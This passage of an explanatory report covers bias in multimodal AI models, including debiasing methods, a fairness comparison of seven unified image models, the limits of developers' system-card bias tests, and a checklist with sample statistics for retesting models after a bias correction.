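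The example answers show gender differences that the scores can miss. Before the correction, Janus-Pro wrote that many female CEOs are mothers who balance work and home. After fine-tuning, it no longer mentioned motherhood, but it wrote that a female CEO may be expected to promote diversity and inclusion. The published excerpt about a male CEO does not mention this expectation.

OmniDebias has been tested only with text and images, not with audio, video or sensor data. Lin and colleagues write that audio and video need further research. The method needs matched inputs that differ only by group, which are particularly hard to make for accents because voice-cloning software may weaken the accent it is supposed to reproduce.

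### Fairness in interpreting and generating images

A model can treat groups fairly when it interprets pictures and still draw mostly one group. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, tested seven models that both interpret and generate images, using 52 occupations and three attributes: gender, age and skin tone. They measured whether the models' accuracy and choices differed between groups when interpreting images, and how evenly the models generated people from different groups when given a neutral prompt such as a job title. Higher scores are better.

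| Model | Fairness in interpreting | Fairness in generating |
|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 74.4 | 50.0 |
| BAGEL | 71.5 | 82.6 |
| Show-o | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| BLIP3-o | 62.1 | 35.3 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
| VILA-U | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 32.8 | 56.8 |

Harmon had the best score for interpreting and the second worst for generating. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.13, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The two columns use different measures, so the table shows how the models rank on each task, but not that Janus-Pro is fairer at generating than at interpreting.

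Specialised image generators did better than these combined models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 273 and FLUX.1-dev scored 94, compared with 83 for BAGEL, the best combined model. Software assigned the people in the pictures to groups and was right 88 percent of the time, so labelling errors may have affected the scores. Equal representation is only one possible standard. Zhao and colleagues separately scored how well the pictures matched real employment statistics, and no model was best on every measure.

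They then looked for the cause in two models. In BLIP3-o, the parts that interpret images and text showed little bias, but the layer that passes instructions to the image generator amplified it. In Harmon, the bias grew during the first ten steps of image generation. A correction to the image encoder would miss both problems, because they arise after the encoder has run. These experiments did not test any corrections, so they only offer a reason why one might fail to carry over.

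*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compared ways to correct bias in models that match images with text. Methods that corrected both the image and the text representations produced consistently fairer results than those that corrected only the text, in classifying images and in finding images that fit a description. These models compare the two representations directly, so bias left in either one can affect the match.

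### What developers test before release

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The main published bias tests use text, so a company choosing a model may not find results for each kind of input in these reports.

The image test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines pictures with requests that OpenAI does not allow and measures how often the response is safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small drop in the hate category was not statistically significant. The test does not compare how the model describes or advises people of different races or genders, so it can't detect, for example, a tendency to mistake a Black doctor for a nurse.

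The same card has separate tests for users under 18, for whom the model should answer differently because stricter rules apply. The card's health results are overall averages, which do not show whether advice is equally good for different groups of patients. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical uses, but it could still have a gap between groups like the one researchers found in models using vital signs.

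The bias chapter of a recent Anthropic system card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), the text test on which BBQ-V is based. A good BBQ score is weak evidence of how a model handles pictures, because all the models in the Melange tests chose "unknown" less often for pictures than for text.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains the even-handedness test, which checks whether a model treats opposing political views equally thoroughly. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and AI models grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent. A tester could extend the test to images by using the same prompt to request a summary of each of two rally photographs that differ only in the slogans on the signs.

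When OpenAI prepared the speech features of GPT-4o, outside testers looked for bias and for ungrounded inferences, guesses about a speaker that the recording does not support. Such testing can find serious failures, but it does not measure a gap between accents unless the testers use matched recordings.

Relevant information may also appear outside a main model's card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1. A company comparing these products with Gemini 4 or an open-weight model should ask each developer which groups it compared, which kinds of input it used and how many people appeared in the test. A developer that says it tested for bias may have used only a text questionnaire, even for a product that people mostly talk to.

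### What to test again after a correction

Outside developers can run most of these checks because the checks require only the model's answers. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends evaluating general-purpose systems under different design decisions and inputs, since nobody can foresee all their uses. A product team can limit the checks to the inputs and outputs its product supports.

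1. **The original test, with new people.** Use faces, voices or patients that the developer did not use to make or adjust the correction. An improvement that disappears with new people was probably specific to the first set.
2. **The same content in every kind of input.** Ask a question in writing, in speech and with a picture. Include mixed inputs, such as a spoken question about a photograph, because people will use them.
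3. **Every kind of output.** Check short answers, long advice, generated images and, if the product offers them, coordinates or actions. Speech models that learned to avoid stereotypes in multiple-choice questions improved only partly in longer tasks.
4. **Attributes that the correction did not target.** Leave at least one out of the correction entirely, as Lin and colleagues did with socio-economic status. Compare the result with that of a plain fairness instruction.
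5. **Combinations of attributes.** A model can improve for women on average and for Black people on average but not for Black women.
6. **Cases in which the attribute should matter.** A model should still use age and sex to estimate kidney function, and a description should still mention a child if the user asks who is in the picture.
7. **Accuracy and refusals for each group.** Scores can converge because the model now serves everyone badly or declines more often.
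8. **The system as users receive it.** Test it with its real prompts, filters and image sizes, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

For each combination, the tester should count the answers that changed in each direction. Suppose a correction to image answers fixes 12 stereotyped answers in a set of 300 spoken questions but creates 30 new ones. By the coin-flip calculation, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.8 percent of the time. That is significant for a single planned test, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 11 combinations, which requires a p-value below 0.0045. The tester should run more spoken questions before release, because the harm to users from ignoring a real deterioration could outweigh the effort of the extra test.

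To show that a correction is harmless, the tester should decide in advance how much worse the results may get for any combination of input type and group, and collect enough cases to rule out a larger loss. If the correction changes one answer in ten, equally often for better and for worse, about 250 independent cases per combination give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a net loss of five percentage points.
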